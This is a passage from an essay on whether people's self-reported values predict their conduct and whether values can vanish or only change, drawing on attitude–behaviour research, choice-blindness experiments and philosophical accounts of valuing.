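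Lee, Bardi and colleagues found in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that a value was more closely related to conduct among people who considered it more important. This makes sense, because someone who cares little for adventure could spend his Saturdays in many different ways. But the researchers relied on people's own reports of their everyday behaviour. Someone who likes to think of herself as kind could exaggerate both how much she values kindness and how often she acts kindly, and the two reports would then match even if neither was accurate.

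Studies of what people actually do can give less encouraging results. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (2025) describes two studies of how personal values and social norms affect behaviour. Values and norms had highly consistent effects on what people intended to do, but these effects did not carry over to what people did.

Other people's ratings are a partial check on self-reports. *Value structure and priorities* cites a 2009 study by Kibeom Lee, Michael Ashton and colleagues, which compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by those who knew them. The two sets of ratings agreed about as well on two broad dimensions of values as on basic personality traits, but less well on the ten separate values. But friends don't judge by conduct alone, since they have also spent years listening to the person talk.

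A personality trait is usually defined as a fairly stable pattern of behaviour, thought and emotion. If people's answers about their values merely summarised how they usually behave, those answers should be very similar to their answers about their traits. *Personality traits and personal values* combined 60 studies and found that traits and values were related as expected, but generally not strongly. This suggests that people asked about their values do more than describe their habits. A behaviourist could reply that these people are describing their aspirations.

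Reports can also help explain why people in general do something. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* proposes looking at which values are associated with a kind of behaviour, and applies this to helpful and harmful behaviour by combining earlier studies. If hospice donors tended to rate benevolence highly but cared no more than other people about power, that would be some evidence that donors don't usually give for status.

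### The hotels that said no

Sociologists distrusted questionnaires long before Schwartz. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common in the United States, Richard LaPiere travelled across the country with a young Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to each establishment to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that answered said no.

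Many psychologists took this as evidence that attitudes don't guide conduct. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a group of people or a policy, so it is usually narrower than a value. But the study is a poor test of whether people act on their attitudes. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, mention the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. They also point out that the letter asked what the establishment would do, which is a question about intentions rather than attitudes. Nearly half of the establishments never replied. The staff had also met two particular guests travelling with a white American, whereas whoever opened the letter had to imagine the guests.

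*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that LaPiere's readers misunderstood him. He took a person's true attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he complained that questionnaires fail to measure it. He called what they do measure "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, Sechrest, 2010). On this reading, he had assumed something like dispositional behaviourism from the start. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (Firmin, 2010) defends the study as fairly robust and praises LaPiere for measuring what happened in real life.

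Even if the same clerk had served the couple and answered the letter, it would not be obvious which act showed his values better. He might have disliked Chinese people but let the couple in to avoid a scene at the desk. Or he might have had nothing against them but written what he thought the owner wanted. A similar study in 2012 found that bed and breakfasts ignored or declined emailed requests for a honeymoon room more often when the sender was a man in a same-sex relationship. When the researchers telephoned a different set of establishments, all accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation, perhaps because it is harder to turn someone away in conversation.

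Other researchers compared attitudes and acts in the same people. In 1937 Stephen Corey asked college students what they thought of cheating, then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with how much they cheated. By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with conduct. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above .30 and often near zero. A correlation of .30 means that differences in attitude account for only 9 per cent of the variation in conduct. Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes.

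One explanation was that people gave respectable answers instead of honest ones. Researchers tried to avoid this by disguising their questions or by measuring sweat, heart rate and pupil size. Ajzen and colleagues report that few researchers tested whether these methods predicted conduct better, and that those who did found plain questions worked best.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

People may also be wrong about themselves without being dishonest. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by features such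 as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own choices as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. If so, Ana may be wrong that compassion moved her to make a particular payment. But the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, and may still have been right that they wanted well-made stockings. Ana could similarly be wrong about her motive on one occasion and right about her values, so the study is stronger evidence against reports of motives than against reports of values.

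Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions more directly. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing opposite statements next to the original ratings. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

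People noticed fewer than half of the reversed answers, even when the researchers included cases where someone only later claimed to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the participants' explanations and agreed that 53 per cent had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals.

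Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that such people had no real opinions or that the questionnaire had failed to capture them, because either conclusion would discredit many other surveys. A less drastic explanation fits some of the statements. One principle said that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, and the reversed version said that welfare matters more. Someone who values both and has never settled which comes first can sincerely defend either statement. His answer is still poor evidence of his priorities, which Schwartz's adjusted scores are meant to measure. Such indecision doesn't explain why people also reversed their views on whether an action that might harm the innocent could be permissible.

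Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the trick in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential election. In an online version, people failed to correct 55 per cent of 4,848 altered answers. This version was easier to fall for because it moved each answer only slightly past the middle of the scale. People who missed a change were still less confident in the altered answer than people were in similar unaltered answers. Participants were also better at catching changes on the issues that mattered most to their side, which were the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition supporters.

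The researchers also told people that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. In the face-to-face version, nobody who had a preferred candidate switched. Online, 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier Swedish experiment did change voting intentions, so this result may not hold everywhere. Still, it suggests that a person can misremember an answer about one policy without being equally unsure of everything. Leo might not notice if someone altered his answer about email surveillance, but he would probably notice if the form said that he wanted to go on using heroin.

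### Do people learn their values by watching themselves?

A theory from the American psychologist Daryl Bem would explain why people so readily defend an altered answer. He proposed that people come to know their attitudes partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may say that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought that when the man's inner feelings are weak or unclear, he is in much the same position as anyone else who watches him eat. In the same way, someone who sees a 9 in her own handwriting beside a statement may infer that she agrees with it.

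Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students did a very dull task, and the experimenters then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger thought they had changed their minds to escape the discomfort of having lied for so little. Bem described the experiment to other people, who guessed the same pattern without having told any lies themselves. He suggested that the students had reasoned as these outsiders did, inferring that someone who praises a task for $20 is probably doing it for the money, while someone who does so for $1 probably means it.

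Outsiders can guess the result, but this doesn't show that the students reached it the same way. Later experiments suggested that discomfort plays a part when people act clearly against their views, and that Bem's account works better when their actions go only a little beyond their views. The theory also fits studies mentioned in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, though not everyone accepts those findings.

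If Bem is right, his account gives some support to the evidential claim, that only conduct can be evidence of a person's values. Ana's statement that she values compassion would be an inference from her payments and visits, and a friend who had seen them could make the same inference without asking her. But Bem said only that people learn their attitudes partly in this way, and mainly when their feelings are unclear. Ana also has more evidence than her friend, because she remembers the visits nobody saw and knows whether anyone pressed her to make them. Even if she learned about her values only from her conduct, asking her would be a good way to find out about conduct that nobody else had observed.

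Bem's theory doesn't support the constitutive claim that Ana's valuing compassion is just a pattern in her conduct. If she can infer from her acts that she values compassion, and she could be mistaken, then her valuing it must be something other than the acts she has observed. It could be a judgement or a feeling. It could also be a disposition to act, which nobody observes directly either, so the theory doesn't refute the dispositional version of behaviourism.

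### Asking about the right thing

Corey asked students for their general view of cheating and then tried to predict what they would do on particular tests. Ajzen and colleagues argue that this was the main mistake in the early studies. They say that to predict one act, researchers should ask about that act, with the same target, context and time. In eight studies that compared the two methods, attitudes to the act correlated with doing it at .54 on average, compared with .13 for general attitudes. Pregnant women's attitudes to breastfeeding their babies, for example, correlated at .67 with how they fed them during the first six weeks.

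A question about a specific act helps predict what Ana will do, but is less useful for finding out what she values. If she says she thinks well of giving 50 pounds to the hospice next month, she will probably give it. But she would say the same if she cared only about being on the printed list of donors.

Answers to general questions can predict conduct too, if researchers look at many acts. Louis Thurstone noticed in 1931 that two people could feel equally favourable towards something and show it in different ways. If one churchgoer gives money and another organises the picnic, an observer who counts only donations will think the second doesn't care. In 1974 Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and about 100 religious acts. The attitudes usually predicted single acts poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 were between .61 and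 .71.

Adding up acts helps because the accidents that affect one act, such as a cold or a missed bus, tend to cancel out. Suppose that an attitude has a correlation of r with each act, and that the average correlation between one act and another is c. If every act counts equally, the attitude's correlation with the total of n acts is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

If people's reports correlate .20 with a single act, and the acts correlate .08 with one another, the reports will correlate .48 with the average of ten acts and .67 with the average of a hundred. Wicker's low correlations are therefore compatible with a fairly close connection between what people say and how they generally behave.

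Fishbein and Ajzen's subjects reported their own religious acts, so some of the agreement may come from people describing themselves consistently. But in 1982 James Sivacek and William Crano recorded what students did about a proposed graduation exam. Students' attitudes to the exam correlated at .34 to .43 with three separate acts, such as signing a petition, and at .60 with the three combined. Among the students the exam would affect most, the correlation with the combined acts was .82.

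These results are a good answer to Wicker, but adding up acts removes only influences that vary from one act to another. If Ana wants to look generous, that may affect her donations, her visits and her answers to the questionnaire. The total of her acts would then closely match what she says, though both could come from the same wish to impress her sister.

### Is a report itself conduct?

Anyone in the room can see Ana tick "very much like me", so a behaviourist can't reject her answer as unobservable. Adler counted verbal behaviour along with other behaviour. Even Gul and Pesendorfer, who accepted only choices as evidence, would have to explain why choosing a box on a form doesn't count. If they objected that the choice has no consequences for her, that would show at most that it is weak evidence.

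But counting reports as conduct doesn't by itself fill the gap. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem can apply to what a person would say as well as what they would do. Suppose Leo tells a doctor that he wants to be clean. His statement doesn't rule out any reward function, since he might value heroin and say the opposite whenever anyone asks.

Leo's friends learn more from the sentence because they treat it as testimony, assuming that he means what he says and has some idea of what he values. They can partly check this by asking him again when he has nothing to gain, or by misquoting him to see whether he objects. But any check produces only more conduct, so at some point they have to trust him, much as Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right. If they trust him, his statement is good evidence that he values sobriety and keeps failing.

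A behaviourist who makes the evidential claim can treat Leo's sentence as one more piece of behaviour and use it to predict other behaviour, for example if people who say such things are more likely to turn up at a clinic. But if he accepts the sentence as testimony, he is relying on Leo's beliefs about himself, and his evidence is no longer conduct alone.

A behaviourist who makes the constitutive claim can include speech in the pattern he identifies with a value. Leo's saying that he values sobriety would then be a small part of his valuing it. By the same reasoning, Myrdal's landowners valued honesty a little just because they praised it. The behaviourist could avoid this by counting talk only when the rest of a person's conduct fits it. That would discount the landowners' praise, but on most days it would also discount what Leo says.

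## Can a value vanish, or only change?

A questionnaire or a bank statement is evidence of what Ana values at one time. Neither shows what has become of her compassion if she stops giving after many years. Someone might say that it must have turned into something else, because values change but don't simply vanish. That claim seems to have no standard statement or defence, and people could mean at least five things by it: that nobody loses a value without a cause; that everyone has the same basic values and only their order changes; that a value which seems lost is dormant; that only instrumental values change, meaning things a person wants for the sake of something else; or that anyone who still acts must value something. Some of these are true, but the true ones don't imply that Ana's compassion has survived.

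### Losing, replacing and refining

Nora Ammann, who has written a series of essays on value change, distinguishes three ways a person's values can change. A person may replace one value with another, as when a woman who used to eat meat comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. A person may add a value, as when a man who values courage comes to value compassion as well. Or a person may refine a value they already have, as when a woman who thought that honesty only meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

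When one value replaces another, the old one has gone, so a person who denies that values vanish presumably means that they always leave a successor. Ammann's list has no entry for a value that leaves nothing behind, though she doesn't claim that the list is complete. A successor is easy to find if any later activity counts as one. A man who stops collecting stamps will spend his evenings on something, but his new activity need not carry on what he valued in stamps.

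A society can lose a value even if everyone who holds it keeps it until they die. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Van de Poel (2022) explains in *Understanding value change* that, on this view, a society's values change mostly because one generation replaces another.

A value can also keep governing conduct after people have privately given it up. Van de Poel takes an example from Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms. In some countries where female genital cutting is common, few people support it in surveys. Families may carry on because each believes that the others approve and would punish anyone who stopped. Someone who watched only their conduct would think that they valued the practice. The pattern is reversed in Yemen, where 41 per cent of people favour the practice but its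 prevalence is 22.6 per cent.

Some philosophers think that values cannot change, regardless of who holds them. Van de Poel writes that many value realists, who take values to be independent of anyone's mind, are mainly interested in things that are valuable because of their intrinsic properties. These realists think that such properties cannot change, so the value cannot change either. A realist of this kind can say that compassion would still be good if nobody cared about it. But this is a claim about compassion, and it doesn't help the hospice if Ana has stopped valuing it. Psychologists who study what people value tend to reach different conclusions. According to the abstract of *The Creation And Destruction Of Value*, values often arise from a particular history and context and "can be created or destroyed".

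### Does every loss have a cause?

Williams and Albert point out that values arise from experience, so anything that affects experience can affect them, including changes in population, technology and the economy. If that is right, a person's compassion never disappears without a cause. But a value that disappears for a reason has still disappeared, just as the dodo is extinct even though its extinction had causes.

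People sometimes give up a value for a reason, as when someone thinks hard about two values that conflict and rejects one, but they can also lose a value without having a reason. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The dual route to value change*, propose that people can change their values by an effortful route or an automatic one. They list five things that help bring about change: priming, adaptation, identification, consistency maintenance and direct persuasion. Someone persuaded by a good argument has a reason for her new values, but someone who has adapted to a harsh workplace may have none and may not notice that she has changed.

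Dementia is a clearer case. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall argues that we should usually judge a person's interests by his current values, because they are his latest revision of his earlier views. But a man who can no longer understand what he used to value hasn't revised it. Franklin-Hall therefore thinks that his old values still help to determine what is good for him, as far as they remain relevant to his life. If Ana became unable to understand what a hospice is for, her family might have a good reason to keep up her payments, but it wouldn't follow that she still valued compassion. Franklin-Hall's argument is needed because a person can lose a value without deciding against it.

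### The same values in a different order

One starting assumption of Rokeach's *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) was that all people everywhere have the same values to different degrees. Schwartz took a similar view of his ten kinds of value. According to van de Poel, Schwartz's theory allows the ten to change in importance but does not allow new values. Schwartz thought the ten were universal because they help people cope with problems everyone faces, such as meeting bodily needs, coordinating with others and keeping the group alive. If he and Rokeach are right, benevolence may become the least important of Ana's values, but she cannot lose it.

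But their questionnaires could not show that they were wrong. Anyone who ranks Rokeach's 18 goals must place them all, so a goal that means nothing to her comes eighteenth. The ranks always add up to 171, and one goal can fall only if others rise. People who rate values instead can say that a description is not like them at all, but subtracting their average rating can hide a general loss. Ana scored 5.5 for benevolence and averaged 4.5 overall, so her adjusted score was 1. If she became indifferent to most things and every rating fell by 2 points, her adjusted score would still be 1.

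The claim that everyone holds every value to some degree is trivially true if the degree can be zero. If it must be more than zero, the claim is a bold one about every human being, and the common problems that Schwartz mentions don't establish it. A society may need some people to care about others without needing everyone to. Lists of values also differ in length, from Rokeach's 36 to Schwartz's ten and the six proposed by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia and his colleagues. The broader the categories are, the more a person can stop valuing without losing a whole category. Schwartz would count both forgiveness and loyalty under benevolence, so if Ana stopped seeing anything good in forgiveness but remained as loyal to her friends as ever, she would still count as valuing benevolence.

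Studies that follow people over time find that their priorities change. Steinert's *Interdisciplinary Value Theory* (2023) describes several. Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits through their training, psychology and business students through their courses, and Polish migrants after their move to Britain. In all three groups, people's values came to fit their new lives better, and the migrants' values changed most. Finnish students gave more weight to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only briefly. In eastern and central Europe, however, Schwartz and two colleagues found no significant effect of communism's collapse on people's values five to six years later.

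When one value becomes more important to people, the values opposite it in Schwartz's circle usually become less important. This is partly arithmetic, because adjusted scores have to balance, so when one rises, another must fall. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which value falls, so the fact that it tends to be an opposite one is evidence that people's priorities change together.

Averages for a whole country are harder to interpret. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) discusses how Americans ranked the same 18 goals in 1968, 1971, 1974 and 1981. Even if the national ranking had been identical every time, individuals could have changed a great deal. If half the country moved equality up three places and the other half moved it down three, its average rank would stay the same.

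Experimenters have changed people's values on purpose. In a study by Sharon Arieli and colleagues, which Steinert mentions, people persuaded themselves that benevolence mattered and still rated it more highly up to a month later. Rokeach confronted people with a conflict between their values and their picture of themselves. In his best-known experiment, he told students that others at their university had ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that these other students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many of his subjects then moved equality up their lists.

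People in such experiments may guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Rokeach had a partial check on this. A civil rights organisation later invited the students by letter to join, with no apparent connection to the experiment. Those who had gone through the confrontation were more likely to respond than those who hadn't, even more than a year afterwards, so the changes weren't limited to questionnaire answers. But all these studies measured only whether a value had become more or less important, and their questionnaires could not show whether anyone had lost one completely.

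### Barak's depression

A value that seems to have gone might still be there, just as a sleeping person still knows French. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) describe Barak, who for years is a good partner to Abby. He works through tensions with her, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then his work gets harder, he loses touch with close friends and his health declines. He starts to forget what Abby needs, but when they talk about it, he tells her that he still values their partnership. Eventually he becomes severely depressed and almost entirely stops acting, feeling and thinking as he used to towards her. If asked, he sincerely says that he values the partnership as before.

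Jahn and Beck use Barak to distinguish two accounts of valuing. On the surface account, to value something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. These include dispositions to feel and deliberate as well as to act, so Schwitzgebel's account is of this kind. On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable, and the dispositions are usually effects of that state. The state may be a belief, as Smith thought, or a desire, as Lewis thought, so not everyone who accepts a layer account is a cognitivist.

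While Barak is well, he values the partnership on both accounts, but for different reasons. When he is severely depressed, he no longer values it on the surface account, because he lacks nearly all the dispositions. On the layer account he may well value it, and his sincere statement is evidence that he does. In between, when he and Abby have their talk, he still fairly clearly values it on the layer account. On the surface account it is uncertain whether he does, since people can disagree about how many dispositions are enough.

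A defender of the surface account might object that the depression only masks Barak's dispositions. If a drug would lift the depression and bring back everything he used to do for Abby, then perhaps he had the dispositions all along, just as a glass in bubble wrap is still fragile. Jahn and Beck reply by distinguishing the disposition to give Abby's needs special weight from the disposition to do so when not depressed. Barak has lost the first and kept the second, and they think valuing requires the first.

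They admit that people who accept the surface account can disagree about this. The choice determines whether Barak's value is lost or dormant, but nothing he does or would do can settle it, because both sides agree about how he acts when he is depressed and how he would act after taking the drug. Nobody thinks that Barak stops valuing his partnership when he has flu, but a friend who allowed for every such condition could excuse any lapse. Schwitzgebel's appeal to normal conditions has the same problem.

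The layer account is weak here too, because so much depends on Barak's word. He may be remembering that he used to value the partnership, or saying what he thinks a decent man would say. Another depressed man might say that nothing matters to him, including his wife, and be devoted to her again by the summer. If sincere statements decide the question, Barak's value survived his illness and this man's didn't, although the two may have been in much the same condition. A layer theorist can avoid this by saying that the second man's state was still there but he couldn't reach it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum say something similar about beliefs. They think one part of the mind can sometimes reach a belief more easily than another part can. Barak might be able to reach his judgement about Abby when he talks but not when he decides whether to get out of bed. That would be a real explanation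 of his behaviour if psychologists could find independent evidence of the two systems.

Jahn and Beck don't decide between the accounts. They think a similar dispute about belief depends largely on what people want the concept for. Those who favour inner representations want to explain behaviour, while Schwitzgebel wants to know how people will act when it matters and to discourage them from using what they sincerely say to excuse what they do. Abby has an interest in both. She needs to know whether Barak will help her this week, and the surface account is a better guide to that. If she is wondering whether to stay, she also needs to know whether he is likely to recover what he has lost.

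### Extinction and return

Behaviourists have their own evidence that something can outlast the conduct it used to produce. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food stops coming. Psychologists call this extinction. Despite the name, the habit may not be gone, since Pavlov noticed that an extinguished response may come back after a rest.

In a 1979 study, the American psychologists Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a signal by following it with shocks in one kind of box, then gave the signal without shocks in a different box until the rats stopped reacting to it. The fear returned when the rats heard the signal in the original box again. Later experiments by Bouton and others found the same effect in rats that pressed levers for food. Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place. The rat also learns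 that the signal is safe or the lever useless, and this new learning is tied more closely than the original learning to the place where it happened.

A behaviourist can define dormancy without mentioning judgements. A disposition is dormant if the person doesn't show it now but would recover it in the old surroundings, or after a much shorter period of learning than she first needed. Suppose Ana has given nothing for a year, and then one afternoon on the ward where her father died makes her start again. Her brother spends the same afternoon there and goes home unmoved. If they had seemed equally indifferent that morning, their different responses are a good reason to say that her compassion was dormant and that he had none to recover.

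But cravings also return. Leo might stay off heroin for months in another town, then want it as badly as ever when he gets off the train at home. His disposition to want it lay dormant, but his friends wouldn't call it a value. Bouton's findings help an observer decide whether a disposition has gone, but the observer needs other grounds to decide whether it was ever part of a value.

They also do not suggest that every lost value is dormant. A person could keep calling a value dormant however long it failed to reappear, because the right surroundings might still come. The claim is informative only if it implies some present difference between someone whose compassion is dormant and someone who never had any. For a cognitivist this could be a stored judgement, and for a behaviourist a readiness to relearn. Advanced dementia may destroy both, in which case the value is lost rather than dormant.

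### Do only instrumental values change?

Ammann argues that human values are malleable, mainly because the human mind is limited. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people meet situations they have never considered and have to form a view about them. If they had held all the relevant values from the start, a child's mind would already contain everything she will ever care about, which is hard to believe.

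Ammann argues that the same beginnings can lead to different values, in answer to the possible objection that a child has latent values that unfold as she grows up. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state with a monopoly of force can keep the peace. If either could have happened, her early hatred of violence didn't contain the later value, and her experiences helped to form it.

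A reader objected in a comment that Ammann was describing changes in instrumental values. The reader wrote that we don't want to lose or change the values we have for their own sake. On this view, we may want our views about how to organise society to develop, but then our final value is that they develop in a certain way, and we wouldn't want to give that up. The online essay *Value systematization* has definitions that fit this position. It defines values as what someone finds desirable for its own sake, and strategies as ways of achieving goals. People typically discard strategies, it adds, when they stop being useful.

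Neither the comment nor the definitions show that final values stay the same. A man may want never to stop loving his wife and still stop. The commenter conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have unchanging final values and often can't tell which of their values are final. Even if people discard strategies that have become useless, they may discard other things too.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave a more worked-out defence of stability in "De gustibus non est disputandum" (1977). They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. To do this they distinguished what people buy from what they ultimately want. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each later hour gives more of what she wanted from the start. Roughly,

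appreciation = hours of listening × skill.

If her skill doubles, an hour of music gives her twice as much appreciation. She listens more, and an observer might think she has acquired a taste for music. Stigler and Becker would say that she always wanted musical appreciation and can now produce it in less time.

The same reasoning works for passions that fade. Suppose Ana's sister spent her weekends climbing when she was young and now goes sailing. She wants excitement from both. At 25 she got 3 units of it from an hour's climbing and 2 from an hour's sailing. At 50 her knees hurt, and an hour's climbing gives her only 1. Her love of climbing has gone, but her desire for excitement hasn't changed. This would be a good explanation if she took up climbing again after a knee operation.

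Ammann objects that explanations of this kind are too easy to give. She imagines Garry, who learns to love poetry. Someone determined to deny that his values have changed can say that he always wanted pleasure and has found a new way to get it. One could say this whatever Garry came to love, so it doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz. Stigler and Becker are less open to the objection when they tie a change to something measurable, such as hours of practice. But it applies in full if Ana's sister has perfect knees and is simply bored with mountains, and an economist concludes that her stock of mountain appreciation must have run down. The economist might still have good practical reasons for holding tastes constant, but those reasons aren't evidence that people's final values never change.

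Some value changes are instrumental. Van de Poel discusses the contraceptive pill, which many people credit with changing sexual morality. A mother who disapproved of sex before marriage only because it could leave her daughter pregnant might have dropped her objection once the pill was available, without caring any less about her daughter. A mother who thought chastity good in itself had no such reason to change her mind, so if she did, she lost a final value.

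Someone who loses their faith may lose only a belief, or may lose a value too. Suppose two priests stop believing in God and give up prayer, which made sense to them only while they thought someone was listening. One says he would worship again if he could believe, while the other says he would no longer think God worth worshipping even if God existed. The first has lost a belief, though perhaps his devotion survives without anything to be devoted to. The second has lost his devotion too. He may well have kept something deeper, such as a love of truth or a need for community. But he may have loved truth just as much when he also loved God for God's own sake, so the survival of one final value doesn't show that he never had the other.

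### Does everyone who acts value something?

Williams and Albert exclude reflexes, such as blinking, from what they call value behaviour, but they include purposive action. They find three kinds of value in any purposive act: the person wants something, succeeds or fails in getting it, and feels pleasure or pain. On the broadest definition they mention, a value can be anything that interests someone. By that definition, a woman who reaches for the salt values something, and she can't act for a purpose without having values.

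This is close to true by definition, and it says nothing about which values a person keeps. Write H(v, t) for "she holds value v at time t". The claim is that as long as she acts,

∀t ∃v H(v, t),

or at every time there is some value that she holds. It doesn't follow that

∃v ∀t H(v, t),

or that there is some value that she holds at every time. A shop may always have a customer in it without anyone having been there since it opened. Ana could lose every value she has today, one at a time, and never be without any.

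Even the first formula may be false if "value" is used more strictly, to mean something a person considers worth pursuing across many situations. A person could then get through a day on passing desires alone, as Frankfurt's wanton always does.

People with certain brain injuries come closer to losing all their values at once. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. These patients might sit for hours without doing anything, or apparently wanting to, though their intelligence was largely intact. When prompted, they could carry out quite complicated tasks. A behaviourist would find them hard to classify, because they have many dispositions to act when asked but very few to act unprompted. Valuing something seems to include acting on it without being prompted, so their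 condition looks more like a loss of values than a loss of abilities.

In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who hardly spoke or moved after a stroke. After she recovered, she said that her mind had been empty and that nothing had mattered. If her memory was accurate, for a time she made no judgements about what was worthwhile and had no wish to do anything, which is different from caring about her family or friends but being physically unable to act.

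Yet she recovered without having to relearn whom she loved, so something must have preserved her attachments. Whether to call it a value depends on the same choice as in Barak's case. A cognitivist who thinks that a value can be a stored judgement will say that she had her values throughout. One who thinks that valuing requires feeling or deliberating in certain ways, as Scheffler does, will say that her values vanished and came back. Her case refutes only the idea that a person must at every moment care about something in a way that affects what she thinks and does. It leaves open the claim that anyone who *acts* must value something, because she was hardly acting.

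### When Ana stops giving

A year without payments is compatible with all of these possibilities. To say what has happened to Ana's compassion, a behaviourist has to look at what she would do in other circumstances and a cognitivist at what she now thinks, though the two will often reach the same answer.

| Why Ana stops | On a dispositional account like the behaviourist's | If valuing is believing something good |
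|---|---|---|
| She finds out that the hospice wastes its money, and looks for a better one | She still values compassion | She still values compassion |
| She is depressed and helps nobody, but sincerely says that compassion matters | She has lost the value, unless only her dispositions when well count | She still values it, if she is right about what she believes |
| She decides that compassion is a weakness, but goes on comforting people whenever she can | She largely keeps the value | She has lost it |
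| Dementia leaves her unable to understand or respond to suffering | She has lost it | She has lost it |

A behaviourist who says in the second case that the depressed Ana has lost her compassion is judging her as the hospice would, by whether she helps. In the third case he has to say that Ana is still compassionate and is mistaken about herself, and most people who saw her with a crying child would probably agree. Cognitivists don't all give the answers in the last column. On Scheffler's account, the depressed Ana may not value compassion, because believing that it is good isn't enough. The Ana who thinks it a weakness doesn't value it either, because she lacks that belief.

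Now suppose that Ana is healthy, has plenty of money and knows that the hospice does excellent work, but has stopped caring. She says so without embarrassment, and she feels nothing when she spends an afternoon on her father's old ward. The loss will have had causes, even if nobody knows them, and she will go on valuing other things. She would still have to put benevolence somewhere on Rokeach's or Schwartz's form. A behaviourist could insist that some other place or person would bring her compassion back, and a cognitivist that she still believes in it deep down. Her friend has no reason to believe either of them unless they can say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.
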